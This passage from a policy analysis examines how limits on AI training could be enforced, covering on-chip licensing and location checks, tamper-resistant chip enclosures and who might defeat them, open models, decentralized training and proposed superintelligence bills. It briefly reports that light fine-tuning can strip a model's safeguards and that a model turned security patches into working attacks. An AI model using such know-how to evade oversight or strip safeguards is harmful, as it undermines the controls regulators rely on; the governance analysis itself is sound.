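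The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that its chip sales pose no greater security risk than "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though the company never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

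According to Transformer, Nvidia says its chips can already gather the timing data. That makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible, but a company can still reasonably oppose being required to support them.

### Who holds the keys

The most serious objection is that whoever can withhold a licence can shut down somebody else's data centre. Most proposals would at first give that power to the United States or an American company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many countries would find this unacceptable.

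The usual reply is to share the power by requiring all of a group of governments, or a majority of them, to approve each licence. This would prevent one government from quietly approving its own forbidden run, but it protects much less well against shutdowns. If every government must approve each renewal, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing. A majority rule avoids this, but a coalition could still cut off a country it disliked. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

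The controls could also become tools for surveillance. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted phone calls if they showed they had authority. People objected to the threat to privacy and to weaknesses in the technology, and few used it. O'Gara and colleagues take this as a warning, and would monitor only the riskiest hardware and design the controls to reveal as little as possible. They also point out that authoritarian governments already have other means of surveillance, such as facial recognition, though this will not reassure people who object to adding another.

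### New weaknesses in security

A mechanism that can stop a chip is an obvious target for attackers who want to shut the chip down, and a reporting channel might leak trade secrets. CNAS replies that on-chip controls don't need secret monitoring or back doors, because the user would make a claim and the chip would supply evidence for it. CNAS also wants the government to pay outsiders to look for flaws. Other researchers propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor so that anyone could examine it.

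This is a good answer for attestation, where a failure mostly produces a false report. A failure in a licensing system could be much worse. If an attack kept the licence issuer offline for long enough, every chip that depended on it would stop, including chips in hospitals and banks. A regulator could reduce that danger with longer licences, but enforcement would then be slower.

### Lost sales

Foreign buyers may prefer a chip that no other government can track or disable, even if it is slower. Supporters reply that chip companies would gain more sales than they lost, because governments could relax export controls on chips they could monitor. In a December follow-up, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions. The text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Huizenga's office, likewise says that the mechanisms could allow larger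 shipments to partner countries.

The bargain makes sense for a country such as Malaysia, where the US government worries mainly about smuggling. It looks unlikely for China now, because the same defence bill would require location checks and still stop sales of the better chips. Nvidia would have to accept the controls first and trust a later government to loosen the restrictions.

### Chips already sold

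Every year of delay adds more chips built without these controls. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour methods that can work on existing hardware, and CNAS suggests that a firmware update could add an early form of licensing to exported chips. That would help with cooperative owners, but such a licence would be easier to defeat than one designed into the chip.

The replacement of older chips would also help, since AI chips may stay in use for only about three years. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, chips made before a new rule would provide only about 1% of it after four years, even if none had broken. Those chips would matter more under a lower limit, since a thousand old H100s could still reach MIRI's cap within weeks but would need decades to reach Aguirre's.

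### Consumer products

Rules for data-centre chips could end up covering the graphics cards in home computers, which do the same kind of arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming cards and most other hardware. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than three in a million.

CNAS also wants to concentrate on data-centre chips, but would allow "some limited mechanisms" on consumer cards if the government ever restricts their export. It would prefer manufacturers to make the two kinds of chip more distinct, so that gaming cards are less useful for AI. Customers have already bought large numbers of gaming cards and linked them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service, and reports in November 2023 described assembly lines converting the cards for data centres. Exempting gaming cards from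 the controls would give more buyers a reason to do this, but including them would mean that millions of people who only want to play games own a computer that reports to an authority or needs its permission to run.

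## Packaging that resists or reveals tampering

Controls built into a chip are only as reliable as the chip's physical protection, because the person they restrict usually owns the machine. Someone who could alter the chip might disable its licence check, and anyone who copied its private key could send false reports to an authority.

### Evidence, resistance and response

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection. Tamper-evident packaging lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not stop it. Tamper-resistant packaging makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. Tamper-responding packaging detects an attack and reacts, for example by erasing the chip's keys. "Tamper-proof" would mean that no relevant attacker could succeed with the skills and money available, which is very hard to guarantee.

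Nuclear inspectors close containers with tamper-evident seals, and on the next visit check that each seal is the original and still intact. Cameras may monitor the containers between visits. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest adapting both methods to data centres, which typically have cameras already. They note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without detection.

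Banks keep the keys for card payments in hardware security modules, which are small computers in protective cases. A single module can combine all three kinds of protection. According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*, the company's Luna module has a strong case that shows signs of tampering, and it locks when it detects a breach until an authorised person clears the alarm or resets the module.

IBM's modules react more drastically to tampering. IBM said its 4758 module would erase its secrets if it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme heat or cold. Tech Monitor reported that the 4758 was the first product to reach the top level of the US government's security standard for such devices, but researchers later extracted a key from that model. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of IBM's newer top-rated modules.

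### The levels of FIPS 140-3

The current version of the standard is FIPS 140-3. NIST, the US standards institute, says it has "four increasing, qualitative levels of security". Physical protection is one of the 11 areas it covers, and AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises what each level requires:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
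| 2 | Signs of tampering, and a cover that hides the inner workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at its covers and doors, with individually identifiable seals |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, plus protection against abnormal operating conditions |

From level 3 upwards, a module must erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering. This suits a bank, because a stolen module is worth little to a thief without the keys. Erasure also works for attestation, because an AI chip without its keys can no longer sign reports. But the chip may still be able to do arithmetic, which is what an owner trying to escape a licence wants. Packaging that enforces a licence must therefore also disable the chip.

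Certification is also slow. IBM's 4770 module reached level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, as NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) records. The US government approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and NIST scheduled all the older certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026 (*FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*). On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still showed two versions of the 4770 under review for the new standard. The delay does little harm here, because agencies may still buy modules on the historical list for existing systems. It would be a bigger problem for AI chips, since a new generation comes out about every two years.

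### Enclosing an AI chip

The most developed proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, the subject of a set of reports commissioned by the British research funder ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor that monitors it. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. An optional version would also disable the AI chip permanently, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses.

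The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could set it off remotely. This partly answers the worry that a foreign government could destroy a country's chips from a distance. It doesn't help if that government can refuse to renew the chips' licences.

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging in size from a single chip to a rack of servers, and note that a whole data centre could count as one. A large enclosure is easier to design and fit around existing equipment, but it has more surface to defend, and one successful break would expose every chip inside.

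Most tamper-responding enclosures use sensors to detect changes in the wall, and these sensors need a battery when the machine is unplugged. Another kind of envelope has slightly different electrical properties from every other one made, and a circuit inside uses them to generate a secret key. Piercing the envelope changes these properties, so the circuit can no longer produce the right key. Anything encrypted with that key becomes unreadable, even if the power was off when the envelope was pierced.

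This idea is elegant but has limits. Working out the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors while the chip is running. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs the encrypted data to run. If every chip of that type needs the same data, one leak from the manufacturer could undo the protection for all of them.

### Cooling and repair

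Bank modules and smart cards produce little heat, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to get out through the protective wall. If the wall sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through it without leaving an opening an attacker could use. One option is to circulate liquid in a closed loop inside the wall and pass only the heat across it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling as unsolved, along with the fast data links that must also cross the wall.

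Sealing a chip also makes it harder to repair. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. A technician would have to open the sealed packaging to fix some of these faults, and each authorised opening would give someone a chance to disguise tampering as repair work.

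Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure. They suggest including spare chips so that the rest can keep working after a few fail. The number of spares needed depends on the size of the enclosure. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 would have about a 97.5% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95^72) and would lose between three and four chips on average. Spares would work less well in a grid network like the one Google uses for its own AI chips than in some other networks, because a single dead chip in a grid disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

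### False alarms

An enclosure can also react when nobody has attacked it. Thales' *Tamper Events* explains that a Luna module halts and goes out of service if its battery runs down, whereas a mild voltage problem only produces a warning. The module's owner can set it up again and restore its contents from a backup, but anyone whose AI chip has blown fuses has to buy another one.

Suppose that each enclosed chip had one false alarm every thousand years on average. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, or about two a week. At $30,000 a chip, this would cost $3 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the chips' total purchase price. Most operators could probably tolerate that, given how often large training runs already stop. Each false alarm would do more damage if 72 chips shared an enclosure, destroying more than $2 million of equipment. No one has yet shown how low the false-alarm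 rate could be around chips that run so hot and use so much power.

### Cost and readiness

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI companies would accept extra costs of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if there were strong support at the top. On a $30,000 chip, that would be $300 to $600, $1,500 or $6,000. These figures are not estimates of what the enclosures would cost.

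Research and development of a working FlexHEG system is estimated to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Even the upper estimate is about 3% of the price of 100,000 chips, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

Time is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne thought a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work to adapt existing methods. If the whole system proved easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could follow within two to four years. Building it into new chips would take longer. They estimate that protected chips would displace the others in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, that would be between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

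The FlexHEG proposal aimed for deployment by 2027, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 taxonomy, still rated it as needing research and development. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure. These might rely mostly on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, which data centres could install much sooner.

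### Who might tamper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides potential attackers into three classes, including commercial actors and well-funded non-state groups. Commercial actors want to avoid the cost of licences or reporting. They would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle deal with. Well-funded non-state groups, working in countries that leave them alone, could physically attack some chips but not on an industrial scale.

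States have specialist laboratories and could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. The taxonomy therefore gives more weight to the risk of a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. Tamper-evident packaging would not reveal such a weakness, because nobody would have to open the finished chip to plant it.

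Companies may be more determined than the taxonomy's first class suggests. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. But every extra person in such a scheme is a possible whistleblower.

### Evidence as the standard

The taxonomy argues that packaging can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive than complying for companies and non-state groups, and leaves traces that inspectors can find if a state attacks its own chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware when they had physical access to it, so governments that wait for perfect packaging may never get it.

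The argument is persuasive for limits on large training runs, where someone cheating would need to tamper with many chips. It is weaker for protecting a model's weights, because a thief might need to break into only one device, and finding the broken seal afterwards would not recover the weights.

Tamper evidence also works only if the attacker minds getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues, following CNAS, sort attackers partly by this. Some will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, while others don't care who finds out. A government that openly abandons a treaty is in the second group, and its rivals would learn nothing new from broken seals. Petrie and Aarne therefore think that tamper-evident enclosures are enough for checking how chips have been used, but that a binding promise about future use needs enclosures that disable the chip when tampered with.

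Inspectors then have to check the seals. Random checks work as they do for missing chips, so if 1% of the seals are broken, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If the inspector recognises only half of the broken seals, that chance falls to 78%, and it takes 600 checks to get back to 95%. This is tedious but possible, because the chips are in one place and the operator has agreed to let inspectors in.

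Inspectors also have to visit often enough. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed cap in 12 days, so a monthly visit might reveal the broken seals only after the model was finished. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any chip that stops sending it. This would reveal tampering sooner, but it requires electronics that detect tampering as well as a seal that shows it.

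Almost none of this applies to a private home. Nobody visits to check the seals, and a government that wanted to send someone would face legal limits on home searches. A broken seal would also be weak evidence of tampering, because people open their computers to clean a fan or add memory. A missing signal might mean only that the owner had switched the computer off before a holiday.

Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, write that it could probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI development. They would leave intelligence agencies to find people who stockpile consumer graphics cards. O'Gara and colleagues concede that many of their methods would no longer be enough if people could train dangerous models on consumer devices.

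An enclosure that automatically disabled a graphics card when it detected tampering would need no inspector, but it would be poorly suited to cheap, widely owned cards. If the enclosure added $500, it would raise the price of a $30,000 chip by less than 2% but double the price of a $500 card. If 100 million cards each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm every year, about 100,000 people a year would lose a working card without having tampered with it.

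## Why limits are hard to enforce on individuals: hardware and open models

Almost nobody could break a cap on large training runs at home, because a home computer is far too slow. An H100, the data-centre chip that MIRI uses as its unit of comparison, does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of its top speed. At that rate, it would need about 290 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts under MIRI's draft treaty, and 79 years to reach the treaty's cap of 10^24. Even at the higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume, reaching the cap would take one chip 32 years.

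Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025, at about 2.1 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it takes nearly five times as long as an H100:

| Amount of training compute | One H100 | One RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts in MIRI's draft) | 290 days | 3.8 years |
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI's limit on post-training older models) | 8 years | 38 years |
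| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 79 years | 380 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 790 years | 3,800 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's current threshold) | 7,900 years | 38,000 years |

Even a hundred of these cards would need almost four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Caps on large runs therefore barely affect individuals today, though a person can do a lot with AI without a large run.

### What a person can do with one card

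The easiest way to get a capable model is to download one that a company has already trained. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models about as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74% on a doctoral-level science test, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

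The largest open models don't fit on a consumer graphics card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at four bits per weight, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 44 RTX 5090s. Most people who want to use it will have to rent chips or pay a company that hosts it, and both leave records that authorities could request.

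Adapting a smaller model takes little computing. By the usual formula, training a 30-billion-parameter model further on ten million tokens, or roughly a hundred books, takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One RTX 5090 could do that in about six hours, although the card's memory may limit the job more than its speed does. MIRI's draft would allow more than 50,000 times as much for post-training an existing model. A small amount of further training can also remove a model's safeguards, as in the experiment that Toh and Jain cite.

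Improving an AI agent may not require training, since the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the software around its model. Someone could try this at home with a downloaded model, though a weaker model would probably gain less.

An agent could also help its owner look for better training methods. An RTX 5090 could finish a run of 10^19 FLOP, the size that Patel and Han used, in about 33 hours, or roughly 20 runs a month. Results from such small runs may not hold for large models, and an individual can't afford the large runs needed to check.

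### How far open models trail the frontier

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many tests, that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. By May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. The gap on the index grew from about seven points to eight. This increase is weak evidence of a trend because it is small compared with the uncertainty in any one model's score, which often spans around ten points.

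Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute put the lag at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

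Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these companies sometimes run the models badly.

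If AI is advancing much faster than it was in 2025, as Amodei says, a four-month lag is also a larger gap in capability now than it would have been then.

Open developers have kept up while using far less computing power than the largest American training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored slightly higher on the index than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which took about 5 × 10^26. Kimi K2.5 therefore used almost 99% less computing power than a model released less than seven months earlier, but Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, and Grok 4 may have used an unusually large amount for its score. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, and GPT-5 scored higher than both.

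### Training over the internet

Individuals can also pool their machines to train a model from scratch. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that the company Pluralis Research opened to the public. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Machines joined and left throughout, and Pluralis added a few of its own. The system was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s in one place.

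*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), published in March, describes a much larger run, which it calls the largest of its kind. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, about 17 at any one time. The organisers expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which very few private people own.

The table compares the main documented runs with Grok 4. The compute figures come from the usual formula.

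| Run | Parameters and tokens | Participants | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion, 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites at once, with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.01% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
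| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 330 machines, open to anyone | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.005% |

Companies have probably trained larger models since Grok 4, so the shares are likely even smaller when measured against today's frontier. Covenant-72B also did only about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Downloading an existing model is a far better option for someone who just wants a capable one.

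Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Decentralized runs also need more compute to get the same result. By a rough extrapolation, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much as one in a single data centre.

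Volunteers with home computers could break a strict cap long before they approached the frontier, if enough of them joined in. Folding@home, in which people lent their computers for research on proteins, gives some idea of how much computing power volunteers can pool. It reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the EU's threshold and 20 times MIRI's cap.

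*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that community training may have "no centralised point of control". So far there has been one. Pluralis decided which machines could join its run, Covenant AI organised the other, and both companies publicised what they were doing, so a regulator would have known whom to contact. In the Pluralis system, however, each participant holds only part of the model and nobody needs to have all the weights. If a group ran something similar without a company in charge, it would be unclear who counted as the developer.

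### Exemptions for small actors

Most of the proposed rules leave individuals out on purpose. MIRI set its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. SB 27's size test is set at $1 billion a year, enough to buy 400,000 RTX 5090s at the 2025 price. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts that President Biden's executive order required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast would need nearly half a million RTX 5090s running at full speed.

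| Scheme | Where its rules start | Effect on someone with one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP of training, or chips equal to more than 16 H100s | May train and run models, but may not do prohibited research |
| SB 27 | $1 billion a year on frontier research, and a model above 10^25 FLOP | None |
| AB 1 | A model above 10^25 FLOP | None |
| EU rules on modified models | A third of the compute behind the original model | None in practice |
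| Khanna's licensing plan | Concentrates on four companies | Probably none from the licences |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A model above 10^25 FLOP, counting the compute behind any model it builds on | Would have to report an adapted version of a large open model |

The last row differs from the others. Under Aguirre's accounting, anyone who fine-tuned Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, even for an afternoon, would have a model with a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to report it to the authorities. The same person could fine-tune for thousands of years under the EU's rule before taking on a developer's duties. Aguirre's method better indicates what the adapted model might be able to do, but enforcing it would mean finding everyone who had adapted a large open model.

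MIRI's limit of 16 H100s on undeclared clusters applies to memory as well as computing capacity. Scher and colleagues thought individuals would rarely own that much hardware, but gaming cards reach the memory limit for about a fifth of the price. Forty RTX 5090s have the same 1,280 gigabytes of memory as 16 H100s and would have cost about $100,000. That is far more than a typical hobbyist would spend, but a small business or a wealthy enthusiast could afford it.

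As a useful side effect, the treaty's memory limit would let people run small open models at home while requiring the machines for the biggest ones to be in declared sites. A cluster that held all of Kimi K3 in its chips' memory, even at four bits per weight, would be just above the limit.

On paper, the limit also covers people who pool their machines. Pluralis's contributors together had roughly the computing capacity of 41 H100s, so their network would have had to be declared. Each Covenant participant would have exceeded the limit alone, since eight B200s have about the capacity of 18 H100s. All four internet runs also used enough compute to require monitoring.

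This would be hard to enforce. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, yet Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to eight. Under their draft, governments would monitor chip sales but not register every chip, partly because they expect few powerful chips to remain unaccounted for outside declared sites. Cloud companies' records don't cover chips that people own themselves.

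### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia, a graphics card manufacturer, made the largest attempt so far to restrict what people do with their own cards. In early 2021 gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid computer owners for doing a particular kind of calculation. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect this calculation and do it at about half speed. It wanted to keep the cards for gamers and sell miners a separate line of products. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards.

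Nvidia's limit on mining speed lasted a little over a year and a half, but it became ineffective well before it ended. Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of its software that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060. Outsiders gradually recovered the lost speed on other cards, and had recovered all of it by May 2022. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards.

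A limit on AI would be harder to design than one on Ethereum mining, which was a single, well-known calculation unrelated to games. Modern games use small neural networks to sharpen their pictures, so a graphics card would have to distinguish permitted AI from forbidden AI. Inspectors can't yet do that reliably even in data centres.

Partial success would also have been useful to Nvidia, since putting off half the miners would have left more cards for gamers. But a limit meant to keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands fails if one capable person defeats it and shares the result. However, Nvidia's limit depended heavily on software, and breaking it was not a crime. A control built into the chip and backed by law would probably last longer, but Nvidia's experience is a reason to doubt that this would work on millions of gaming cards.

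### Whether holding the frontier is enough

Supporters of limits on large companies can argue that individuals don't matter much. People at home depend on models that companies train and choose to publish, so if companies stop improving their models, home users will soon run out of better ones to download. Also, if open models lag behind closed ones, a software company has time to use the best closed model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers can use an open model to exploit them.

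This works only if the frontier stops at a level that is safe for everyone to have. If the leading companies stopped in January 2027 and the developers of open models carried on, then at the recent lag open models would catch up by about May in general ability and by about August in cybersecurity. Models that run on a home graphics card might follow within a year of the halt, if Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds. To prevent this, the limits would have to bind open developers too, and many of the leading ones are Chinese.

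Defenders also have to use their time well, because a few months' lead is worth much less if fixes take too long to reach the people who need them. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The opposing case relies on Scher and colleagues' warning that steady progress would eventually make dangerous training possible on home computers. One RTX 5090 can perform about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so training would have to become about 380 times as efficient for a year on that card to match what a 10^24 FLOP run achieves today. That would take eight years if efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year, about five and a half years at threefold and two and a half at tenfold. Faster cards would shorten that time, but it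 could be much longer if the biggest efficiency gains appear only in large runs.

Which side is right probably depends on the danger. Full recursive self-improvement seems likely to require running many experiments and agents at once, which one person with a few cards can't do. Enforcing limits at the frontier would therefore deal with most of that danger for some years, unless someone finds a method that needs far less compute. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are different, because a single success may be enough and the attacker can start from a model that someone else paid to train.

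For those dangers, how far open models lag behind the leading models is a better guide to the time available than the centuries a home graphics card would need to reach a computing cap. A government would have to act before a company publishes a model's weights, and could do so only if the law allowed it.

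## Why limits are hard to enforce on individuals: the law

The simplest way for a government to bind private individuals is to make it a crime for anyone to build certain AI systems. Legislators in Washington and London introduced bills of this kind in September 2026. Neither has come close to passing, but both are detailed enough to test against existing law.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that has, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing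 the US government. The bill would bar any person or company from developing or deploying either kind.

The first definition seems to have narrowed by the time its sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call also describes AI that exceeds human cognition. Dropping "match" from the definition would make a big difference. In 2024 OpenAI gave a doctoral-level science test to people with doctorates in the relevant subjects, who averaged about 70%. EXAONE 4.0, which runs on one gaming graphics card, has since scored slightly higher.

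The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Violations could bring prison terms of up to 20 years "in some cases", according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The sponsors compare these terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

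The pause could affect a private person sooner than the ban would. If "development" includes adapting an existing model, anyone who fine-tuned Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which is above the bill's limit, would be breaking the law. A court might well read the word more narrowly, but a person who risks prison needs to know beforehand whether fine-tuning is illegal.

Cappelletti thinks a Republican-controlled Congress is unlikely to pass the bill. It will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

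### The Sobel bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* credits the drafting to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. The version ControlAI published, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A model that outperformed every human chemist and lawyer would not meet this definition unless it could also do that.

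The draft criminalises much more than this definition covers. It would be an offence to develop such a system or to "facilitate" its development, intentionally or recklessly. Facilitating includes work designed to make an AI system materially better at any of four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Intentionally pursuing automated AI research would be a separate crime. An individual could go to prison for life for any of these offences.

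None of these provisions has a size threshold. Suppose a hobbyist repeats the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment at home, letting an agent choose and test changes to its own code overnight. No person approves each stage in advance, so the experiment fits the draft's description of automated AI research fairly closely. The hobbyist could argue that one home computer would barely bring superintelligence nearer, but the draft's test is what would happen if the research objective were achieved, not how far this person could get. The home secretary could narrow the description by regulation.

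The government will not support the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that ministers considered it the wrong approach, despite a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from MPs and peers of several parties. Figueiredo (2026) adds in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had set out a nearly opposite aim in *Artificial intelligence update*, telling Parliament that Britain should develop and deploy the most advanced AI.

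Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Bills from backbench MPs often fail at this stage because they run out of debating time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. Sobel's bill almost certainly got no debate that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later, on 19 November, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, used that debate to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but a backbench debate can't change the law.

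### Knowing what the law forbids

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people would have to guess what it means. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague because it made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court added that a standard such as "substantial risk" is usually acceptable when a jury applies it to something the defendant actually did.

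The AI bill's phrase "can easily be modified" resembles wording in American gun law, which covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that applied this wording to some kits of gun parts. One person who had never seen such a kit before had turned one into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. So a court would not necessarily reject the bill's wording.

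The comparison works less well for proof. Everybody knows what a finished gun is, and an expert can time how long it takes to assemble one, but nobody can try every possible change to an AI model. Few people could have predicted the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains by looking at the language model inside it, which never changed. A change can also become easy because somebody else invents it, so a person could lawfully start running a model in January and be breaking the law by June without having altered it.

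The bill also needs a standard for human ability. EXAONE may beat scientists on a written exam, but that doesn't mean it could run their laboratory. A defendant and a prosecutor could each produce a long list of tasks that supported their side, and a jury could not tell from the phrase "most domains" which tasks to count.

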